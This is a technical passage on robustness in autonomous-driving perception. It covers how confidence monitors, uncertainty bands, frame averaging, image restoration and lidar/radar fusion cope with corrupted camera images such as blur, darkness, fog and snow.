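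The model's confidence, measured as its highest class probability, can help detect degradation without extra computation. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.916 between average confidence and accuracy across batches of images. In *Mint*, the total variance of the embeddings had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy over 76 combinations of corruption and severity. Both figures describe groups of varied images. A low average confidence shows that many predictions in a batch are probably wrong, but it doesn't identify the frame in which the model missed a pedestrian. Consecutive road frames have similar embeddings in any weather, so low variance among them is weak evidence of degradation.

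Adaptation can also make confidence a less reliable warning signal. According to *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), methods that adapt CLIP by making its predictions more confident give high confidence to wrong answers on corrupted images. A monitor should therefore use the original model's confidence, which requires running an unadapted copy if the working model adapts. Even then, it should not rely on confidence alone, because some generative models stayed confident under glare.

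Any monitor that checks every frame needs a very low false-alarm rate. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per hour requires a rate below one in 100,000. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection, and it helps less than it would if errors in neighbouring frames were independent.

### A wider uncertain band

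A system that classifies hazards by whether a score is above or below zero can report "uncertain" when the score is within a distance $m$ of zero. If a corruption never changes the score by more than $m$, every remaining yes or no verdict matches the one the clean image would get from the zero threshold alone.

The difficulty is that the "uncertain" band must be wide. Even mild corruptions can make the embeddings of ImageNet pictures drift by 0.4, and at that drift the upper edge of Richards's cone allows the score to change by up to 0.028. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 (an invented figure). A band of ±0.028 would then cover 84% of all frames. The car would brake almost constantly if it braked for every "uncertain" frame, and it would still miss hazards if it ignored the label.

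A band on only one side of zero flags fewer frames than one on both sides. In Richards's data, motion blur, low light and JPEG compression mostly lower the score, so the risky frames are those that score just below zero. Treating them as possible hazards would recover some of the hazard verdicts lost to corruption, but would add false alarms on quiet roads. Occlusion raises the score and would need the opposite adjustment, so this method requires a monitor that can distinguish these types of corruption. A band cannot correct a verdict that was confidently wrong on the clean image, and a band around zero is misplaced if zero is the wrong threshold.

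### Averaging over frames

Averaging the score over $n$ frames reduces random fluctuations. If each frame's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

Averaging over 15 frames, or half a second of video, reduces the standard deviation of the error by 74% if the errors are independent between frames, but by only 5% if their correlation is $\rho=0.9$. Averaging should help with sensor noise, which is new in every frame. It is nearly useless against a water drop, which stays where it is, or fog, which affects all the frames alike.

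Averaging over 15 frames also delays the alarm. If a child steps out and the score jumps from −0.01 to +0.01, the average turns positive after a quarter of a second, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 3.5 metres. If the earlier score was −0.03, indicating a safer road, the delay grows to three eighths of a second and 5.2 metres. A hazard that is in view for only a few frames may never raise the average above zero. Using the highest score in the window instead would avoid the delay, but a single false peak would then trigger an alarm.

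Networks that combine frames before making a prediction can do better than averaging because they can learn which parts of older frames still apply. Xie and colleagues compared three versions of SOLOFusion, a detector that uses past frames, and found that the share of its clean score each version kept depended on the corruption.

| Version | Cameras missing | Frames missing | Motion blur | Darkness | Snow |
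|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 65.0% | 56.2% | 66.6% | 52.0% | 27.3% |
| Long history | 65.1% | 51.3% | 71.3% | 58.0% | 30.5% |
| Both combined | 70.7% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 48.8% | 25.6% |

The combined version works best when images are missing, since older frames can replace them. It keeps the smallest share of its performance in darkness and snow, perhaps because the older frames are just as bad. In another detector, BEVFormer, errors in the internal features built up over consecutive corrupted frames, but they were still smaller than when the detector ignored earlier frames.

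### Restoring the image first

Restoration is meant to remove corruption from a frame before CLIP processes it. It can make the frame more like the encoder's training images but cannot recover lost information, so it should help most when the corruption is moderate.

The formulas for the corruptions show where this becomes difficult. If low light multiplies every value by 0.2, dividing by 0.2 restores the brightness, but it also makes the sensor noise five times as strong. For real fog, the inverse of the optical model is

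$$x=\frac{x'-A(1-t)}{t},\qquad t=e^{-\beta d},$$

which requires the distance $d$ to every object. With $\beta=0.04$ per metre and a pedestrian 60 metres away, $t$ is 0.09, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.11. That is more than the first level of ImageNet-C. CLIP's resizing averages some of it away, but the restoration has still exchanged fog for the kind of damage that CLIP tolerates worst.

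Neural networks can restore images more cleanly because they have learned what roads usually look like, but this can also lead them to hide hazards. A network may replace a patch of mud with empty asphalt, the most plausible filling, when there is a cyclist behind it. The restored frame may then match "a clear lane ahead" and pass the quality check. Smoothing can likewise remove a distant pedestrian along with the noise. A cautious design would run the monitor on the original frame, score both the original and restored frames, and treat a disagreement as a warning. This adds the time for restoration and a second pass through the encoder.

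### Lidar, radar and a clean lens

Lidar measures distances with its own laser light, so it works in the dark, and radar waves pass through fog far better than visible light does. These sensors provide information that processing a bad image cannot supply. But neither can detect which signal a traffic light is showing, and heavy snow or fog degrades lidar data too.

RoboBEV tests how much adding lidar to cameras helps. BEVFusion, a detector that combines the two, scored 0.714 on clean input, while a lidar-only version scored 0.693 and a camera-only version 0.412. Motion blur reduced the combined score only to 0.698, but darkness reduced it to 0.679, below the lidar-only version's clean score, because the network kept using the dark images. Liao and colleagues' planner showed a similar weakness when its lidar failed to help in strong darkness.

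Switching to the lidar-only version when the images are dark helps only if the monitor detects darkness fairly reliably. The switch gains 0.014 in darkness but loses 0.021 in good light, so on these figures it gives a net gain only if more than 60% of the switches happen in real darkness.

Relying on the stronger sensor also creates a risk. When Xie and colleagues removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car, BEVFusion's score fell from 0.714 to 0.334, below the camera-only version's score. With no lidar at all, none of the camera-lidar detectors worked. Training had made them so dependent on lidar that intact cameras could not replace it.

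Some image degradation is best prevented at the sensor. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heating elements and automatic cleaning that keep the sensors clear, alongside cameras, lidar and radar that complement one another. The software also recognises snow, slush and ice, and reduces speed when the tyres lose grip. This is the company's own account and gives no figures for driving with degraded cameras. Cleaning addresses occlusion more directly than any change to a hazard score because it restores the view that dirt had blocked. It doesn't help with darkness or with fog between the car and a pedestrian. In those conditions, slowing down gives the sensors more time and shortens the car's stopping distance.
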